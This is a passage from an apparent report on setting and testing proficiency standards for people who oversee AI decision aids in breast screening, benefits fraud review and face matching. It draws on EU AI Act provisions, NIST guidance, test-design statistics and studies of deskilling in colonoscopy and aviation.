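| Required level | Recalls at least 80% of women with a visible tumour that the AI failed to mark correctly, and no more than 10% of healthy women. Identifies at least 95% of examinations outside the boundary |
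| Conditions | Usual workstation and usual mix of cases, no more than 40 examinations an hour, and a break after each hour |
| Information | Earlier mammograms, recorded symptoms, the reason for the handover and the AI's marks, but not its overall score. About 14 in 1,000 handed-over examinations show cancer |
| Authority | May recall any woman whatever the AI shows, may ask for a second reader without giving a reason, and may stop taking cases if the AI seems faulty. The overseer must respond the same day |
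| If the reader falls short | A second reader checks the reader's cases until a retest. The overseer first checks whether the conditions above were in place |
| Review | Every year, after any software update, and whenever the share of cases handed over changes by more than 5 percentage points |

The limit of 40 an hour leaves some slack. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 67 seconds on each examination without the "normal" tag. At that pace, a radiologist working without a pause would read about 54 an hour.

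The 80% requirement is demanding. In the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, median sensitivity was only 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The standard therefore counts only visible tumours, meaning those a panel of readers found without AI. A programme whose own readers can't reach 80% even on these tumours should reconsider having a single reader.

### What NIST recommends

MAP 3.4 in the NIST Playbook calls for proficiency standards but doesn't set one. NIST suggests that organisations identify the skills and proficiency that operators, practitioners and other experts need, and develop training materials on how to use the system and where it falls short. It also suggests certification procedures for operating a system "within defined contexts of use", with information about what lies outside those limits. Under such a procedure, a radiologist certified to use one AI in one screening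 programme would need a separate certificate for work in an emergency department.

NIST also suggests that organisations declare features of the AI that could distort people's decisions, for example through selective adherence, and track how people perform in each configuration. Both suggestions help with the list of failures. But NIST sets no proficiency levels and gives no sample standard, so an organisation can follow every suggestion and still certify people who catch very few errors.

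### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties concerning general AI literacy on nearly every organisation that supplies AI or uses it professionally. It also imposes duties concerning human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits and AI in many medical devices. Cabral (2025) explains that people who oversee a system need specialised knowledge of it, whereas the literacy duty calls for more general knowledge.

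The literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act took effect in February 2025 and originally required organisations to make their best efforts to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The Commission proposed removing it, but legislators softened it instead, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, now requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Its preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

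According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Commission's guidance did not require organisations to measure what employees knew, even under the stricter wording. An organisation can therefore comply with Article 4 without knowing whether its employees are proficient.

The amended article requires the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to adopt recommendations on literacy. It doesn't seem to have done so yet, as none of the Board-endorsed documents listed by the European Commission is about literacy. Member states presented their own work on the subject at the Board's meeting on 18 November, and the next meeting is expected in early March (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) proposes three tiers of objectives according to how a person interacts with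 AI and what the consequences could be.

The oversight duties are closer to a proficiency standard. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its assigned overseers to do five things. In advisory use, these overseers may be the practitioners themselves. The right-hand column below lists ways a benefits office could test each ability in an officer who sees fraud scores.

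| Ability in Article 14 | A version the office can test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Picks out the claims with foreign pensions, on which nobody has tested the AI |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Clears at least 70% of honest claimants whom the AI wrongly flags |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows that about 35 of every 100 claims scoring above 80 were fraudulent last year |
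| Disregard or override the output | Records a different decision in the live software without needing a supervisor's approval |
| Intervene or stop the system | Halts it safely within five minutes in a drill |

The second row goes well beyond the legal text, which only requires the system to enable people to remain aware of the bias. Awareness is a weak goal, because a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

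The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Organisations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not set a level of competence. In practice, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Test results against a proficiency standard would be much better evidence of competence.

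Article 26 also requires organisations to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A tumour missed in cancer screening may not appear for two years, so a screening programme that wants to calculate catch rates should keep its logs longer if data protection law allows.

The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. But an organisation that relies on human involvement to stay outside the GDPR's limits on automated decisions needs proficient staff now.

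A European standard on human oversight is also in draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, set a deadline of 7 October for public comments. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as mainly for organisations that put AI on the market, so a hospital or benefits office will probably still have to write its own standard for staff.

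### What other fields offer

The closest equivalent is the type rating, which an airline pilot needs in addition to a licence to fly a particular model of large jet. Pilots earn it partly by handling failures such as the loss of an engine, usually in a simulator. An AI standard can likewise name the system it covers and test people mainly on what goes wrong. However, engineers know fairly well how an engine fails, whereas an AI's failures may come to light only after months of use.

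For mammography, US law instead bases the standard on the number of cases read. A physician must interpret 240 examinations under supervision within six months to qualify, and at least 960 every 24 months after that. Clinics must audit their results, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for readers.

The total number of cases read is a poor measure of proficiency once an AI removes the easy ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 examinations in 24 months, and an AI then takes over 56.7% of them, the share that PRAIM's software tagged "normal". The radiologist would read 866 and fall below the minimum. At PRAIM's cancer rates, those 866 would still include about 12 cancers, the same as the original 2,000. The radiologist's skill might suffer from seeing fewer normal images, but the total wouldn't show whether it had. A standard for deferred use should count cancers and normal cases separately,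 and use both counts to supplement a test.

Experience can be poor evidence of proficiency, as face matching shows. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on software that screens passport applications by listing possible matches for a face. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If an authority judged competence by years in the job, this check could catch far fewer errors than expected.

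The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidelines for this profession, distinguishes a quick check at a counter, a review of candidates found by software, and a full examination of the kind used in court. It expects the most training for full examinations. A benefits office could likewise require more proficiency from officers who can stop a payment than from those who can only ask a claimant for documents.

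The human readiness level scale, a 2021 American standard (ANSI/HFES 400-2021) listed among NIST's references for MAP 3.4, rates a system rather than its users' proficiency. Its nine levels run from basic research on the people who will use a technology to successful use in service with continued monitoring. Levels near the top require that representative users have tested the finished design in realistic conditions. An organisation should make sure that its AI has reached that stage before it tests individual staff. If most experienced practitioners then fail, the system or the working conditions are more likely to be at fault than the people.

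### Blame without control

A standard can give an organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

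In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but criticised Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

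A standard that said only "the operator must monitor the road and intervene" would have made Vasquez's position worse. The law may increase this risk because, according to the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely a person followed the oversight instructions will matter if an AI does harm.

The best reply is to put the organisation's duties in the same document as the person's. In the example for screening readers, the programme must provide time, information and authority to stop, and the overseer must check that it has done so before concluding that a reader is at fault. The third step of the procedure also protects staff, because it removes any duty to catch errors they can't see. NIST likewise treats oversight as a shared responsibility that won't work without commitment from the whole organisation.

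This answers only part of Elish's criticism. An internal document doesn't bind a prosecutor, and a lawyer could use a reader's certificate to argue that the reader should have known better. But having no standard doesn't protect operators either. A reader who can show that the programme demanded 70 examinations an hour when its standard allowed 40 has a defence that Vasquez lacked.

### Standards for systems that keep changing

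Another objection is that the standard will soon be out of date. An AI product may change several times a year, and if it runs on another company's language model, its behaviour can change without the buyer knowing.

Splitting the standard into a main text and an annex makes software changes manageable. The main text covers the role's decisions and authority and the number of misses the organisation tolerates, none of which depends on the software version. The annex lists the current version, its failures, its operating boundary and the resulting catch rate. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes, including changes to any underlying model, early enough for the organisation to rerun its test cases and revise the annex.

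The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades the differences between related aircraft from A to E to decide how much retraining pilots need. At the lowest level, a pilot only has to read about the difference, while higher levels require practice in training devices or simulators. An organisation could similarly send staff a note about a new screen layout, but retest them if the AI begins to miss a different kind of tumour.

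The grading depends on accurate information about the change. The FAA let pilots of the previous Boeing 737 move to the 737 MAX after computer-based training, without time in a simulator. The MAX had new software, not described in the pilots' manual, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the FAA required simulator training. Boeing had a commercial interest in keeping the training short, and an AI vendor has the same interest in calling an update minor. Buyers should therefore use their own test cases to judge the size of a change.

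The required catch rate also changes when the AI improves. If a new version fails to mark 20 of the 600 cancers correctly, down from 60, and the programme still tolerates 12 misses, readers need to catch 40% of those 20. These cancers will probably be harder to see, so the lower rate may be no easier to reach. If the number falls to 12 or fewer, the programme no longer needs readers to catch this kind of error. It should then either tolerate fewer misses or reconsider which of the three uses it needs.

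## Testing whether an operator meets the standard

The most direct way to find out whether someone meets a proficiency standard is to give them cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong, and count how many they get right. This takes hours of staff time and a lot of preparation, so many organisations settle for evidence that is easier to collect, such as a certificate, a quiz or the person's own opinion of their skill.

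### Why certificates, quizzes and confidence are weak evidence

Many agencies treat attending a course as proof that staff can compare faces for passports, border control or police work. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four such courses and compared them with people who took unrelated training. Two one-hour online courses and a half-day course did not improve accuracy. The 204 trainees on the half-day course had done this work for seven years on average, and 93% believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on only some tests.

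People also judge their own skill with AI poorly. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, pooled three studies in which adults rated their own AI literacy and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, so ratings from another questionnaire might match test scores more closely. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found only weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.24, between 288 teachers' scores on the parts of a self-rating questionnaire and the parts of a test. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings predicted neither how they managed their use of a language model nor how well they did on a science task with it.

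Quizzes are somewhat better than self-ratings. Verí describes a 20-question test on generative AI that was the better predictor of performance on tasks with such a system. But general quizzes can miss what a job requires. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) describe teaching AI skills to small groups training for robotics work in the US Navy. Trainees improved on quizzes about each module but not measurably on a general AI literacy test.

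Bogart and colleagues also wrote questions about naval scenarios, including one about how vague repair reports would affect an AI that predicts landing-gear failures. Scores on these questions correlated at 0.61 with success at choosing and labelling images to train a model, compared with 0.43 for the general test. But the general test correlated more strongly with success at another practical task, and only ten people completed everything, so this is weak evidence in favour of scenarios. General tests also go out of date; for example, one question in the original version was based on the assumption that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems.

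A short quiz is still worth giving first, because the office can find out in a minute whether a benefits officer knows that claims with foreign pensions are outside the operating boundary. An officer who doesn't know this will not treat those claims correctly. If the officer does know, the office still has to test whether they notice such a claim among 50 others.

### PERFORMS, a test for people who read mammograms

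All breast screening readers in the UK must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), a long-established performance test that issues a set of 60 difficult cases twice a year. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Experienced radiologists choose the cases from mammograms that screening centres contribute, and outline each tumour using the biopsy report. Readers view the images in their usual clinical environment, mark anything suspicious and rate it from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more means they would recall the woman.

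About a quarter of the breasts in these sets contain cancer. In ordinary screening the figure is about 8 to 15 per 1,000 women, according to *Look how far we have come*, so it can take years to judge a reader from live results alone. Judging how a reader handles the AI's errors would take even longer. In the example in the last section, the AI failed to mark 60 cancers correctly among 43,000 examinations. Someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see about 7 such cancers annually, so it would take about three years to see 20 and seven years to see 50.

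PERFORMS scores give some indication of how readers perform in live work. Chen and James (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance*, found that readers with unusually poor scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 7.9 for other readers. For someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, the programme's minimum, that means three or four fewer cancers detected annually.

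Researchers have also given the test to AI systems. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* describes a 2023 comparison on 120 examinations, in which an AI from the Korean company Lunit performed about as well as the human readers. Taib and colleagues, whose work Lunit funded, later compared the AI with 1,258 readers on 600 cases in ten sets, and the AI did better overall. At the company's recommended threshold, it found about the same share of cancers as the readers but raised far fewer false alarms.

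The study also shows why a test should require readers to mark where the problem is. The average reader recalled 87.5% of breasts with cancer, but marked and recalled only 83.2% of the tumours. Some of the difference probably comes from readers who recalled the right breast because of the wrong spot.

### Separating skill from willingness to say yes

Anyone can find every cancer by recalling every woman. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well a person tells positive cases from negative ones and how readily they say yes. The usual measure of the first is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

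d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, no matter how often they say yes.

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the average reader recalled 278 of 318 breasts with cancer (87.4%) and 184 of 882 without (20.9%). The z values are 1.15 and −0.81, so d′ is 1.96. The same calculation for the AI gives:

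| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 278 of 318 | 184 of 882 | 1.96 |
| AI at the recommended threshold | 282 of 318 | 111 of 882 | 2.36 |
| AI at a lower threshold | 293 of 318 | About 184 of 882 | 2.23 |

With the lower threshold, the AI found 11 more cancers and raised about 73 more false alarms. Its d′ hardly changed, because it had become readier to say yes without getting better at telling the cases apart. (The small drop arises because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.)

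A candidate who fails with a good d′ but a low hit rate is too reluctant to say yes, and may only need to hear that. A candidate who fails with a low d′ needs to get better at reading the cases.

In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set on harmless features that don't need a recall, because false alarms were increasing. Chen, James and colleagues report in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* that 317 readers took regular sets before and after it, and their recall rate was significantly lower afterwards, which is an improvement only if they still found the cancers.

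The opposite shift, towards recalling more women, can also look like progress. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked 41 readers' test results to changes in the number of cancers they found in real screening. Detection rose more among readers with high sensitivity on the test (correlation 0.69), but also among those with low specificity (−0.53). Some of them may simply have become readier to recall women.

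### Putting the AI into the test

Readers take the PERFORMS test without AI, so it measures their expertise in mammography. To test proficiency with an AI system, the organisation has to show the operator the AI's output. The following design is for a benefits officer who sees fraud warnings from an AI. The office's standard requires officers to clear at least 70% of the honest claimants whom the AI flags.

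The cases should be past claims for which the office knows the truth from an investigation or a random review. The seeded errors should be ones the current version of the AI made on such claims. Made-up errors are easier to produce but may be more obvious. Officers should use the live software, with the usual links to payslips and records, and have no more time per claim than they get at work. The software should log whether they opened the AI's output, because someone who never looked at a wrong warning hasn't shown that they can resist it.

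The test document should state the share of seeded errors and how it compares with the AI's error rate in live work. The test should also include a separate group of claims that lie outside the operating boundary. An officer passes that part by recognising those claims and ignoring the AI's output on them, even if the output is right.

The test should also include anything else the standard requires, such as halting the system in a drill. For AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, the operator's job may include limiting permissions, noticing that a plan has gone wrong and restoring an earlier state. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all of this, so an organisation that uses agents will have to write its own exercises.

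If officers normally see the warning first, recording their first answers to calculate the two reliance rates may change how they work. In that case, the office can use earlier candidates' results to divide the claims into two equally difficult halves and record first answers on only one half.

### Scoring one candidate

In this invented example, an officer judges 150 claims, then sees the AI's output on each and judges the claim again. For simplicity, the AI never misses a fraud.

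| | Claims in the test | Share of live claims | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly flagged (seeded errors) | 50 | 10% | 46 | 42 |
| Fraudulent, flagged | 30 | 5% | 18 | 25 |
| Honest, not flagged | 70 | 85% | 63 | 68 |

The officer's catch rate is 42 out of 50, or 84%. If the officer changed answers only towards the AI's, they kept 42 of the 46 right answers that the AI contradicted, so relative self-reliance is 91%. They also accepted 12 of the AI's 19 corrections, so relative AI reliance is 63%. This officer resists bad advice well but could make more use of good advice.

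The officer got 127 claims right alone (85%) and 135 with the AI (90%), while the AI alone got 100 right (67%). These percentages are misleading because AI errors are far more common in the test than in live work. Weighting each row by its share of live claims gives 89% for the officer alone, 90% for the AI alone and 95% for the officer with the AI. An office that looked only at the raw scores might decide to switch the AI off.

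Each requirement needs its own pass mark, since an officer who is excellent on ordinary claims but never recognises a foreign pension will still do harm. Verí proposes that a high score on one part of such a test should not make up for a failure on another, though nobody has yet validated that rule.

### How many seeded errors are enough

A candidate whose true catch rate is only 65% would catch at least 15 of 20 seeded errors (75%) about one time in four. To show that a candidate's rate is above 70%, the office has to set a pass mark that someone at exactly 70% would rarely reach; the usual limit is 5% of the time.

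If the true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching exactly *k* of *n* errors is:

(number of ways to choose *k* of *n*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

With *n* = 20 and *p* = 0.7, the chance of catching at least 18 errors is 3.5%. The chance of catching at least 17 is 10.7%, so the pass mark has to be 18. The table shows the same calculation for longer tests.

| Seeded errors | Pass mark | Passes if true rate is 70% | Passes if true rate is 80% | Passes if true rate is 90% |
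|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 3.5% | 21% | 68% |
| 50 | 41 | 4.0% | 44% | 98% |
| 100 | 78 | 4.8% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

Nearly a third of officers with a true rate of 90% would fail a test with 20 seeded errors, but only about 2% would fail one with 50. Even with 50 errors, an officer with a true rate of 80%, who comfortably meets the standard, is more likely to fail than to pass.

A test can pass someone who falls below the standard or fail someone who meets it. Suppose that 80 of 100 officers have a true rate of 90% and the other 20 have a true rate of 70%. The short test would fail about 45 officers, including 26 good ones. The test with 50 errors would fail about 21, including 2 good ones. Each test would pass about one of the weaker officers.

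An office that can't run the longer test could lower the pass mark instead. If the mark were 14 out of 20, almost every officer with 90% accuracy would pass, but so would a quarter of those with 60% accuracy. Whether it is worse to pass a weak officer or fail a good one depends on how the office uses the result. If a second officer checks every accusation of fraud, a lenient mark does less harm. If an officer who fails loses the job, the office should use a longer test or allow a retake.

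Retakes also let weak candidates pass. An officer at exactly 70% who may take three versions of the short test has about a 10% chance of passing at least one. It is better to fix the number of attempts in advance, add the results together and apply the pass mark for the combined number of errors.

With 20 extra claims outside the operating boundary, the test above has 170 claims. At ten minutes per claim, an officer would need 28 hours to finish them, or nearly four working days. A radiologist who reads 40 examinations an hour would finish 170 in just over four hours. Cutting the benefits test to 20 seeded errors, while keeping the same proportions, would save 17 hours.

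The office can save some time by ending an officer's test once they have missed 10 of the 50 errors, because they can no longer reach 41. It can also pool its officers' results. If ten officers each face 20 seeded errors, the 200 results give a fairly precise figure for the team. That may be enough to show whether the AI and its staff work well together, but it isn't enough to certify any one officer.

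Many published experiments are much too short to certify an operator, though they weren't designed to. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician in the group given flawed advice faced three errors that had been inserted deliberately. Someone who catches 70% of such errors would catch all three about a third of the time.

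### Testing the person and the AI separately

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as a companion to its risk management framework, advises organisations to "delineate human proficiency tests from tests of GAI capabilities" (MAP 3.4). GAI is generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST doesn't explain the advice, but the benefits example suggests a reason. The AI is right on 90% of live claims, so an officer who accepts all its answers will also be right on 90%. Anyone who sees only that score might think the officer competent.

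The confusion can also make the AI look better than it is. If a vendor reports its product's accuracy "with expert review", some of that accuracy may come from the experts. If an update makes the AI more accurate, officers' scores with it will probably rise even if they have learned nothing.

The same cases can test both the person and the AI if the organisation scores them separately. PERFORMS does this when people and an AI read the same mammograms independently. RSNA reported in August 2025 that researchers planned to study how well small, difficult sets like these evaluate AI compared with much larger collections of cases.

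The other actions under MAP 3.4 in the Profile include certification programmes that test how well people manage the risks of generative AI and interpret where content came from. Like the Playbook, the Profile recommends tracking results and involving practitioners in testing, and sets no pass marks. It adds that the tests should cover crises and ethically sensitive situations.

### A breast-imaging test with cases from a language model

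Writing good cases takes expert time, and a language model can do some of the work. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases to two radiologists' specifications, and the radiologists checked and edited each one. The cases described a patient and her mammogram or ultrasound findings in words. Each had two versions, one with a reasonable AI estimate of her cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

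Twenty trainee radiologists in Turkey each saw one version of every case. The table shows how often they chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

| | AI estimate reasonable | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the case was malignant and the AI's estimate was too low, early-stage trainees chose correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was reasonable. Advanced trainees were almost unaffected, whereas wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The difference is probably partly because the trainees' cases stated the findings in words, so nobody had to spot a tumour, and partly because the AI's errors were large.

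In 19.4% of the cases where trainees saw a wrong AI estimate but still chose the right diagnostic category, they chose the next step that the estimate implied. A test of the category alone would have missed these mistakes, so candidates should also have to say what they would do next.

Every case came with an AI estimate, so the study can't show how the trainees would have done alone. Early-stage trainees put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category even when the estimate was reasonable, which suggests some of their errors came from a lack of expertise. Each trainee saw only seven or eight wrong estimates. Someone who catches 70% of wrong estimates on average would catch all of eight about 6% of the time, so even a perfect score would not meet the 5% limit.

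### What can make a test misleading

Tests usually contain more errors than live work. Half the AI estimates in the Turkish study were wrong, and people who keep encountering errors will probably look harder for them, so the catch rate on a test is best treated as an upper estimate of the rate at work. Chen and James's study is reassuring about PERFORMS, but its readers were looking for cancer without an AI, and the result may not carry over to people looking for an AI's mistakes.

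Candidates also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The office can partly check this by comparing how long they spend on each case in the test and at work. If an officer takes 12 minutes per claim in the test and 6 at work, the test shows what the officer can do with twice the usual time. In the Turkish study, trainees answered an online form without supervision or a time limit, so they could also have looked things up or asked someone.

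Cases leak when colleagues discuss them or candidates remember them from last year. If an officer who truly catches 70% of errors already knows the answers to 10 of the 50 seeded errors, the officer's chance of passing rises from 4% to about 20%. The office should draw each test from a larger pool of cases and retire any that candidates suddenly find easier. Language models make it cheaper to replace written cases, though experts still have to check them. The AI's developer shouldn't have access to the cases, because training the AI on them could remove the errors that the test depends on.

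Experts disagree on the answers to some cases. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed a study in which 57 professional examiners compared pairs of photographs. For one pair that showed the same person, 21 examiners leaned towards a match, 14 leaned against it and 22 were neutral. The study's organisers could score this pair because they knew who was in the photographs. If they had taken the answer from a panel of examiners instead, it would have depended on who was on the panel.

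Test organisers should look for an independent source of truth. PERFORMS uses biopsies to confirm cancers and three years of normal follow-up to confirm that women are healthy. The Turkish study treated whatever its two radiologists had agreed on as the right answer, so a trainee who disagreed with them might have been right. Where no independent answer exists, the organisation can have several experts answer separately and accept any answer that a good share of them gave. It could also drop the disputed cases, but that would make the test easier than the job.

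Facial examiners take regular proficiency tests, which laboratories need for accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The tests that Aggadi and colleagues analysed had 20 comparisons each. If half the pairs in such a test show different people, an examiner who gets all ten of those right could still have a true error rate as high as 26% on such pairs.

In these tests, examiners also rate how strongly the evidence supports each answer, and an AI proficiency test could require the same. Aggadi and colleagues estimated the real strength of the evidence from the spread of examiners' answers. For the pair with the clearest support for a match, the evidence was about 27 times as likely if the photographs showed the same person as if they didn't. More than half the examiners had called this "strong support", a phrase that some forensic guidelines reserve for ratios of 1,000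 to 10,000. A court that followed those guidelines in interpreting the phrase would give the match far too much weight, even though the examiners had the right answer.

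## Keeping operators proficient after deployment

A test result describes one person using one version of the AI on one mix of cases. It goes out of date if the person's skill fades, the vendor changes the model, or the cases stop resembling those in the test. An organisation needs to notice each of these changes and decide in advance how to respond. The rules below are for a benefits office whose officers see fraud warnings from an AI, and the figures are invented.

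| What changes | What to monitor | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's skill | Catch rate on seeded errors, time per claim, months since the last unaided claim | Retrain and retest if the catch rate falls below 70%, or after three months away. Retest everyone each year |
| The model | The vendor's notices, and a fixed set of old claims that the office reruns every month | Retest if more than a fifth of the AI's errors on the set are new |
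| The cases | Share of claims flagged, share outside the operating boundary, share of flags that prove right | Recheck the AI on recent claims if any share moves by a quarter. Retest officers if the AI now makes different errors |

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

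Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen, and the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

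| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But the clinics had also become much busier. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an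 average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

The rate with the AI on was also below the old unaided rate, which is odd if the AI helps and only unaided skill had suffered. Something that affected all the work, such as the heavier schedule or a general drop in the doctors' attention, could explain it.

The fall was also largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high figures tend to move back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, this is limited evidence against such a loss, because the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, and getting worse at spotting small growths might not affect how many advanced ones they find.

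In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that when a tool does a task reliably, people practise it less and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that the study is "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

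### Studies that found no loss

At a Japanese centre, half the endoscopy units had AI from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched examinations and found no decline in unaided detection over the three years. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

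A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the patients in the two groups of rooms may instead have differed despite the matching. In either case, a clinic that tracks only the adenoma detection rate could miss a change in how many large adenomas and invasive cancers its doctors find.

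In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
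| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The experienced doctors showed no clear loss, but the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter in an outage, because staff would still be used to having the AI. Organisations should therefore test unaided performance during a period when staff normally work with AI.

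### What pilots forget and what they keep

Airlines have worried for decades about how automation affects pilots' skills. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

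In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots' control skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised after switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer and noticing failed instruments. Their results on these tasks were related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

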